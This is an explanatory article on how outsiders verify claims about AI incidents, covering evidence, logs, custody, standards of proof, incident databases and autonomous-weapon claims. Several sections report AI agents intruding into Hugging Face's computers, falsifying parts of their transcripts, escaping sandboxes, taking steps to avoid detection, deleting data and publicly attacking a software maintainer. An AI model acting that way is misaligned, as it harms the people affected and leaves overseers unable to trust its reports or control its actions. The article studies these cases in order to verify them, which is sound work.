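# Independent verification of claims about dangerous AI incidents and deployments

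## What a claim about an AI incident asserts and what would prove it

In independent verification, someone other than the party making or denying a specific claim gathers and judges evidence to decide whether the claim is true. Claims about AI range from a customer saying that an AI product deleted company files to a government accusing another of fielding weapons that choose their own targets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, separates verification from evaluation, which it defines as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Someone can measure a model's abilities carefully without learning what it did on a particular occasion.

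An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use led to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's fuller definition, which covers direct and indirect harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have led to such harm but did not.

Many of the claims made in 2026 concern AI agents. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* (2026) explains that a language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, so it can delete a file, spend money or break into someone else's computers. OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an AI-hosting company, in July 2026.

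### Four assertions in one accusation

Most accusations about AI combine four assertions: that an event happened, that a particular AI system caused it, that the event caused harm, and that it broke a stated rule or promise. One assertion can have overwhelming evidence while another has none.

In a hypothetical case, a dairy distributor says that an AI agent it rented from a developer erased its delivery schedule one night in March. The distributor also says that £60,000 of milk spoiled as a result, and that the developer had promised its agents would ask before taking any irreversible step.

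A technician can easily check whether the schedule vanished by comparing the database with the previous evening's backup and looking up the deletion in the database's logs. If the backup already lacked the schedule, the claim fails, and there is no need to investigate whether an AI was responsible.

Attribution means establishing which system, operator or state was behind an event. If the delete command came from the agent's account but three employees know the password, the distributor needs the developer's records of the session to tell whether the model issued the command. It also needs to know how far a person directed the deletion. The night manager may have typed "delete the old schedule", or "free up some disk space", or nothing about storage.

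That last point causes disputes. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) sorts cases by whether the AI was the actor, with no human directing the harmful act, or a person's instrument. Many cases fall in between. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found that in dozens of recent breaches, people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. One researcher who spoke to Scientific American thought "going rogue" was the wrong description for this: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, stressed in the same article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. The two could agree on every command the agents ran and still disagree about whether to call it "going rogue". An attribution finding is therefore more useful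 if it states separately what the AI was told to do, what it was permitted to do and what it did.

The act also doesn't establish why the model did it. The dairy's agent, for example, may have mistaken the live schedule for a duplicate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action alone cannot establish that a model knowingly worked against its developer's intent, and that researchers investigating alarming behaviour have largely found benign explanations.

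The third assertion is about harm. The milk spoiled, but suppose the depot's refrigeration also failed at three in the morning. The distributor would then have to show what would have happened to the milk if the schedule had survived, and no record of the agent's session contains that information.

To check the fourth assertion, the investigator needs the text of the promise as it stood that night. If the developer promised only that agents would ask "by default", and the distributor had switched the questions off in January, the first three assertions could be true and the fourth false. Real promises are often too vague to test, such as an undertaking to "act responsibly". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has investigated AI incidents from outside the companies, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not generally make standardised claims about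 safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

### Transcripts, logs and custody

A transcript records the instructions, outputs and tool use in one AI run and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. A log is a computer system's record of events on that system, kept separately from anything the AI writes about its own actions.

The separation matters because an agent's account of its work can be wrong or falsified. In one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, all on a small scale (*Brief independent investigation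 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A log that the agent can edit is hardly more reliable than the agent's own account. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

People can alter records as well, so investigators want a chain of custody, a documented history of who held a piece of evidence and whether anyone could have changed it. If the distributor produces a screenshot of the transcript four weeks later, the developer can reasonably doubt it. The evidence is stronger if an outside technician copies the log the next morning and records its hash, a short string computed from the file that will almost certainly come out differently if anyone changes the contents. The hash can reveal only later changes to the copy, so it cannot rule out tampering with the log overnight.

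### Levels of access

What an investigator can establish depends heavily on what evidence its holders will share. Anyone can examine public traces, such as posts, filings and whatever an agent left on open websites. Outside researchers have caught agents this way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* describes a group whose findings about OpenAI's agents on the public internet led the company to admit that standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue. But public material seldom includes the instruction an agent received or its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues criticize incident databases for the same problem, since these depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

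The victim's records can establish when an event happened, its extent, and much of the damage. They may also include the account or network address from which the commands came, but they rarely show which model was using it.

An investigator needs the developer's records to find the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues ask developers, and the firms that deploy agents, to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and to give them to investigators on request, because different causes leave evidence in different places. A fault may lie in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, or in the scaffolding, the code that passes information between the model and its tools. For example, an agent can fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding never passed it all the error messages, but someone who read only the agent's outputs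 would blame the model.

Interviews with staff supply details nobody wrote down, such as who noticed what, which safeguards were on, and which other records exist. The deepest form of access is running the model itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports METR's July 2026 proposal that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wanted them to search the training data for similar episodes and, for the most thorough inquiries, wanted experiments that remove parts of that data and measure what changes. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

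In the dairy case, an investigator could give the agent the same instruction a hundred times, with the live schedule clearly labelled in half the runs. If the agent deleted the schedule only when the label was missing, a mistake would look much more likely than disregard for the rules. This test measures what the model tends to do, so the investigator would still need the session's records to establish what it did that night.

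Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a related scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. They placed the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

### What makes a check independent

An inquiry's independence depends on who sets the scope, who holds the records, who pays and who may publish. It can be independent in some of these respects but not others, as in METR's work on the Hugging Face intrusion. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the range of dates in scope, supplied the transcripts, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. METR disclosed all of this. It also disclosed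 that it knew its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

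In a September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of assessors that includes METR, demanded that outside evaluators get the same access as a company's internal assessors, along with freedom to publish and protection from retaliation (summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Both companies chose their own examiners, a concern that experts raised in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

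The most familiar problem is an evaluator's financial ties to the company it examines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) holds that evaluators should own no equity in that company. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would make assessors less dependent on any single client, although the industry as a whole would still be paying them.

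Publication has been the most contested point. According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and what a company considers secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a risk. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms Anthropic settled on, which give it no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. This is a real safeguard because readers can take known gaps into account, but it doesn't help with a transcript that the company never mentioned, so control of the records is probably the hardest of the four weaknesses to fix.

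### How much proof is enough

Courts and inquiries differ in how sure they need to be. United Nations fact-finding missions commonly report what they have "reasonable grounds" to believe, which means they have enough reliable information to satisfy a sensible observer that the event occurred as described, though other explanations may remain open. The International Criminal Court applies a standard of the same name when it issues an arrest warrant. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a probability above one half. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Judges tend to avoid giving that standard a number, but it is plainly far higher than one half.

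The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the harm from accusing a system, company or state of something it did not do, and *M* the harm from missing a real violation. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from accusing and *p* × *M* from staying silent, so accusing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil court. If a false accusation is nine times worse, it rises to 90%. Pausing the dairy's agent for a day needs much less proof than accusing a state of an unlawful killing.

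Estimating *p* is where intuition tends to go wrong, especially when real cases are rare. Suppose that 2% of suspected cases are real, and that a test catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 suspected cases, 200 are real and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 others. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged case is real:

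(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

Although the test sounds more than 90% accurate, its flag is wrong nearly three times out of four. The flag still raises the probability from 2% to 27%, which may well justify a closer look but does not justify an accusation on the civil standard of proof. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, which an investigator seldom knows well. If 20% of suspected cases were real, the same flag would be right about 82% of the time.

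A second test with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would flag 162 of the 180 real cases and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so a case that both tests flag is real about 87% of the time. If the second test clears a case that the first flagged, the probability that the case is real drops to about 4%.

All of this depends on the evidence being statistically independent. The distributor's database log and the developer's session records come from separate machines and would normally go wrong for different reasons, but two analysts who read the same forged transcript will make the same mistake. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, two flags would raise the probability only to about 40%. If it copied the first result, the probability would stay at 27%.

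Requiring two flags means missing more violations, even when the tests are fully independent. Among the 10,000 cases, missed violations rise from 20 to 38, while false accusations fall from 490 to about 25.

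## Public reports, incident databases and shared chat transcripts

Most people outside an AI company first hear of an incident from a news story or a social media post. Several organisations collect these reports into databases, and journalists and policymakers cite the totals.

### What a database entry establishes

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, a public archive whose numbering reached 1697 in September 2026. It held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) described it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to admit a case if they can identify a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and some harm or near miss, and if at least one source adequately supports the account. To judge causation, editors ask whether the same harm would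 probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a case would qualify if a worker cut the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detected its own fault and shut down.

None of this requires editors to find out whether the source is right. Atherton and McGregor write that the database's governing principle is to record publicly documented allegations, not to adjudicate every factual claim. Editors therefore write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in a title until, for example, a court formally finds a violation or a company admits the event. In one entry from September 2026, which cites a broadcaster's news story, an AI medical scribe "reportedly" added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. To verify the event, a reader would need the clinic's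 recording and the scribe's original draft, neither of which is in the database.

The number of new entries is also a poor guide to how much is going wrong at the time. Another September 2026 entry concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife, but it is based on a local news report from October 2022.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automates nearly the whole process. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article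 separately, and the entry takes the most common label, so an "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them are classified as describing a hazard.

This vote counts three articles as separate sources, even if all three are rewrites of the same press agency story. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, so a correction published the following week may never be added to the entry it corrects. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify what it collects. Its description of the method gives the daily yield as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and about 30 in another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can fall even as harms of that kind become more common.

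The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database and has a language model classify them by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of this step with eight models. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents on five scales, then settled their differences to produce a reference answer. Where the categories had a natural order, MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

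κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two reviewers' kappa was 0.56 for AI Act risk level but only 0.31 for severity of harm, so their weighted disagreement about severity was 69% of what chance would produce.

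The models did about as well as the people on most of the scales, but four of the eight models scored below zero on AI Act risk level. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every scale. The clarifications came from mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. On the scales with one rating per incident, a single changed answer also moves the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

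MIT told the reviewers to use only the reports, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that people and models read the reports in the same way. If a report described a harm that never happened, they could still all agree on its severity.

### Do company filings confirm the reports?

A filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could be good corroboration of an incident, since companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. They then looked for corroboration in each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

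| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Such language has become common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

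Companies mostly disclosed an incident in their filings when it cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in the filings.

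The count of four is fairly reliable, to within about one. A second coder disagreed with all three of the "legal consequence" classifications. Chincholikar and Chawla reviewed these and moved one into the top row. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures, which puts the miss rate below about 7.2% with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, the filings would have identified fewer than a tenth of the 307 incidents.

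The companies did not necessarily break any rule. US law generally requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and it imposed no general duty to report AI incidents during the period. The sample is also narrow, because four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents.

If an alleged incident doesn't appear in the filings, that is only very weak evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose the incident has a 50% chance of being real, and that 2.3% of real incidents and no false ones appear in filings. Finding no mention of it then lowers the probability only to 49.4%.

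### METR's list of 44 agent incidents

AI developers and evaluators can see transcripts that never reach the press. As of mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

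Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and chose the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) and three from one OpenAI blog post. Companies in the assessment shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may simply reflect how much it publishes.

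In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a language model graded each case on overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection. METR found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

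No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an incident in which an agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to be listed. METR acknowledges that there may be far more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

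### How open-source investigators test a claim

Open-source investigators try to establish whether something posted online actually happened, using only public material. Their main manual is the *Berkeley Protocol*, which the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. A blog guide to it, also called *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

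A BBC investigation in Cameroon shows how investigators can check a video independently. In July 2018, a video spread online that showed men in military uniform leading away two women and two small children and then shooting them. Cameroon's government called it fake news.

Investigators look for every copy of the material, especially the earliest, because reposts often cut the footage or add a false caption. Searches in local languages and tips from people who know the area also help.

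Platforms often remove violent videos, so the investigator saves the file early, along with its web address, the time of capture and a hash. OHCHR warns that information cannot count as reliable for establishing facts in a case if investigators use unsound methods to collect and preserve it.

*Authenticating.* The investigator checks whether the footage is older than the caption claims and whether anyone has edited or staged it. Much of the evidence comes from the next two steps, because a forger would have to get every hill and shadow right.

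The BBC team worked out where the video was filmed by matching the outline of a mountain ridge in it to terrain near the village of Zelevet, in Cameroon's far north. They then matched buildings, trees and tracks to satellite images.

To date the killings, the team used satellite images from different years to check when particular buildings in the video had stood. This put the killings between late 2014 and early 2016. A footpath in the video was visible only in the dry season. Finally, the team worked out the sun's position from the soldiers' shadows. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, and that angle, together with the shadow's direction, indicates the time of day and the season. This narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The sun follows much the same course in September, but the footpath would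 not have been visible then.

The government had argued that soldiers in the area did not use such weapons and uniforms. The BBC compared them with other images, including soldiers' own Facebook photographs, and spoke to sources who helped identify some of the men. The government announced arrests in August 2018, and a military court convicted five soldiers in 2020.

This case was so strong because the video, the terrain, the satellite archive and the Facebook photographs came from different people, most of whom had no stake in the claim. A screenshot of a chat gives investigators much less to check. It has no physical details, such as a ridge or shadows, that they could match to a place or time, and the only other record of the conversation usually belongs to the AI company.

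### Reports of scheming on X

The largest attempt to apply open-source methods to AI behaviour came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social media platform X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned or covert but not necessarily both, so an agent that openly ignored an order to stop would count.

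The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything borderline. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including text inside images, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A 5 meant clear evidence of a behaviour for which scheming-related explanations were more plausible than mundane ones, though the evidence might be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful.

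| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts passing the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The abstract describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but elsewhere the researchers define them as reports that may or may not be credible. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

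To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is good agreement, but 52 posts are too few to detect a small rate of false alarms. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a 5 or more to even one in 400 of the posts that didn't deserve it, about half of the 895 would be false alarms.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to filter out fake reports mainly by instructing the scoring model to reject jokes, scams and promotional posts, assess whether the evidence was plausible, and default to "mundane error" when in doubt. These rules probably removed many careless fakes, but they would do little against a competent forger, who would aim for the kind of plausible, well-documented case that scored highly. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic and suggest contacting the people who posted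 them when more certainty is needed.

To find duplicates, software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups with at least loosely similar text if they mentioned the same product and type of action within 60 days. The researchers manually checked every group of three or more posts. Grouping duplicates mattered a great deal because one story about an agent deleting a user's emails accounted for 112 posts.

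The manual check seems to have introduced some duplicates. The researchers split five posts about Replit, an AI coding product, into five incidents. They described one post as "a later report" of a database deletion that another had already covered, one as a follow-up to a third post, and one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion appears to be the one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, nearly three months before the study period began. A few errors like this hardly affect a total of 698, but they show how easily the date of a post can be used as the date of an event.

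The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. The researchers compared this with two measures of discussion volume: posts that passed the first screen, which rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction, which rose 1.3-fold. Incidents rose faster than both, so a general increase in complaints cannot explain the whole rise.

In a regression in the paper's appendix, incidents grew by about 47% a month. Controlling for both kinds of post lowers the daily growth coefficient from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Over the roughly four months between the two periods, the lower rate would produce a 2.6-fold rise instead of a 4.9-fold one.

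### What the 4.9-fold rise can show

The statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation for the increase, but they can't identify its cause. The number of incidents that reach the final list is roughly a product of four quantities:

incidents counted = uses of AI × rate of misbehaviour per use × share that users notice and post × share that pass the screening

Suppose the use of agents doubled, users became 1.7 times as likely to post what they saw, and their posts became 1.44 times as likely to contain evidence good enough to be counted. The count would rise 4.9-fold even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same.

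Something like this is quite possible. The controls measure discussion of AI, but none measures its use. Several new coding models and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out during the study. An agent with access to someone's email can do more damage than a chatbot, and it gives users more to screenshot. Publicity may also have encouraged reports. In mid-February 2026 an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer, and people who read about it may have checked their own agents' behaviour more closely.

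Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether models became more inclined to scheme, and they list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes. They also expect the true number of cases to exceed 698, since many users never post and companies often keep transcripts confidential. Measuring the rate of misbehaviour would require the number of sessions for each product and a random sample of those sessions, judged by the same standard each month, but only the AI companies hold the session records.

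Individual cases can still show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. The best-documented case, and the only incident to score 8, is an AI agent's attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library. After the maintainer rejected code the agent had submitted, the agent published a post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. The submission and the post were public, and the maintainer wrote his own account. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. These instructions are the weakest evidence, because outsiders have only the owner's word that they are complete and that nobody steered the agent.

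Most of the harm in the study was minor or reversible. The more serious cases, such as deleted databases, could have happened because the AI misunderstood its instructions, not because it was scheming. In several cases, the evidence included the AI "admitting" to deception when a user confronted it. Such admissions are no more reliable than an agent's other accounts of its own work.

### Screenshots, shared links and repeated trials

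Anyone can fake a chat screenshot in under a minute by using a web browser's developer tools to change the words on the page. Because the screenshot itself is unedited, an expert will find no trace of image editing. Authentic words can also mislead when the context is cropped out, as when a user tells a chatbot to play a villain and captures only the reply. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to avoid screenshots whose origin nobody can trace. *Scheming in the wild* includes a screenshot that appears to show Claude hiding its reasoning from another model. It is one of the most striking exhibits, but the researchers could not authenticate it.

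A shared link is much better evidence than a screenshot. Many chatbots let users publish a conversation on the company's own website, where they can't rewrite the model's replies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these links impossible to fake, and the links usually show far more of the conversation. However, a link may leave out custom instructions or stored memories that shaped the replies, and the user can take it down, so an investigator should archive it immediately. It also shows only what the model wrote, not what it did. Many of the most serious claims concern coding agents that run outside a chat website, where there may be no link to share.

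An account export, the file of past conversations that some companies let users download, can show exact times and the messages before and after the disputed one. The user could edit the file after downloading it, so it is far more convincing if the investigator watches the download or gets a matching copy from the company.

Repeating the prompt can show whether the behaviour is typical. If a model gives the alarming reply in 40 of 100 fresh conversations, the claim depends little on the original screenshot. A failure to reproduce the reply is harder to interpret. If the model behaves that way once in 1,000 conversations, 100 trials have about a 90% chance of missing it. Yet at that rate a million conversations would produce about 1,000 genuine cases, some of which would end up on social media. The company may also have changed the model since, so the trials would be testing a different system.

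### False claims and false denials

Synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI generates or alters) make it easier to fabricate evidence and to dismiss real evidence. Bayes' rule shows why these two effects go together. A video's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Suppose half of all real events of some kind produce a convincing video. If only 1% of false claims come with one, the video is 50 times as likely when the claim is true, and it raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to about 93%. If AI tools increase that share of false claims to 25%, the video is only twice as likely when the claim is true, and it raises the probability from 20% to only 33%.

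A video that people suspect is fake may be genuine. Their doubt helps anyone with something to deny, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Cameroon's government tried to dismiss a genuine video as fake in 2018, before AI could produce realistic video on demand. An AI company could do the same with an authentic screenshot, and it would often have good reason to be sceptical of screenshots.

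Software that detects synthetic media can help, but it sometimes flags real media and misses fakes, and forgers can test their work against it. Atherton and McGregor have editors attribute such findings, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". It is safer to look for records that the person making the claim could not have controlled, whether the evidence is battlefield footage or a chat. For the killings in Cameroon, these included satellite images taken years before anyone disputed the video. For a chat, they are the company's server records, but the company may be the party denying the claim.

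## Claims that weapons chose their own targets

Video of a drone strike can show where and when it happened, but it rarely shows who or what picked the target. A pilot may have steered the drone all the way in, marked a vehicle on a screen and let the software follow it, or sent the drone to an area and let the software find a target. All three would look much the same to people on the ground. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one."

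Most people in these disputes use "autonomous weapon" to mean one that selects and attacks targets without a person choosing them. Many drones can operate with or without a person choosing the targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that if a weapon can already find and track targets and waits only for a person's signal to attack, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. A remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software. Proving that a weapon can choose its own targets is therefore much easier than proving that it did so in a particular strike.

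### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that circles over an area, then dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the country's arms embargo, described how forces allied with the Tripoli government had driven back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. The Panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

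That "or" means the Panel did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It also gave no date, place, number of drones or number of casualties for such an attack. Even if a weapon can work without a data link, it may have had one at the time.

The sentence about autonomy has no footnote. An earlier footnote in the same account of the campaign lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, without matching them to specific claims. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic.

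The Panel documented other findings far more thoroughly. To show that a cargo ship, the *Bana*, had carried weapons from Turkey to Tripoli in January 2020, it used the ship's tracking record, which had a gap of more than two and a half days, a fuel receipt from Tripoli's port, written testimony from three crew members, and photographs they had taken of military vehicles on board. The difference is probably because the Panel's job was to identify embargo violations, and Turkey broke the embargo by sending the Kargu-2 to Libya, whether or not the drone ever chose a target. The Panel's table of violations lists only the transfer, which the Panel identified on 27 May 2020.

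Journalists focused on the weapon's autonomy. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone that could select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then called this the first known case "if confirmed". A photo caption in Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) dated the weapon's use to March 2020, but the Panel had dated only the start of the Tripoli government's offensive, to 27 March.

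The drone's maker, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive said that an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel at any point before the strike, according to EurAsian Times, which cited Nikkei Asia. Anonymous sources similarly said in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) that the drones flew themselves to the area and operators then decided whether to strike. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, also denied the claim in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, although Lawfare notes that he acknowledged Turkish platforms could field such technology.

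All of these people had reasons to deny an autonomous attack, but STM also had a commercial reason to exaggerate what its product could do. In 2026 STM advertised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargus in a military exercise. In an earlier live-fire test, a single operator supervised a swarm of 20 Kargus as it flew to the target area, according to TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike*. Neither description shows whether a person approved each target.

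Independent analysts mostly concluded that the Panel had not shown an autonomous attack. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first people to write about the passage, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the weapon could attack people autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the Panel never said for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. UNIDIR called it "impossible to say" whether the strike counted as autonomous. It suspected that the drones could pick out moving objects in video but could not set priorities or adapt their tactics. It also argued that programming a drone for a mission is a form of human control.

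Their caution seems right. The Panel gave good reason to believe that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya, but its evidence that they attacked autonomously was a description from sources whom outsiders could not question. Recordings from the control station, or radio monitoring that found no link to an operator during a known strike, would have been much stronger evidence.

### What captured drones contain

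Investigators in Ukraine have examined the components inside the weapons, a kind of evidence the Panel did not publish. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence released details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its main computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module that can run AI models without an internet connection.

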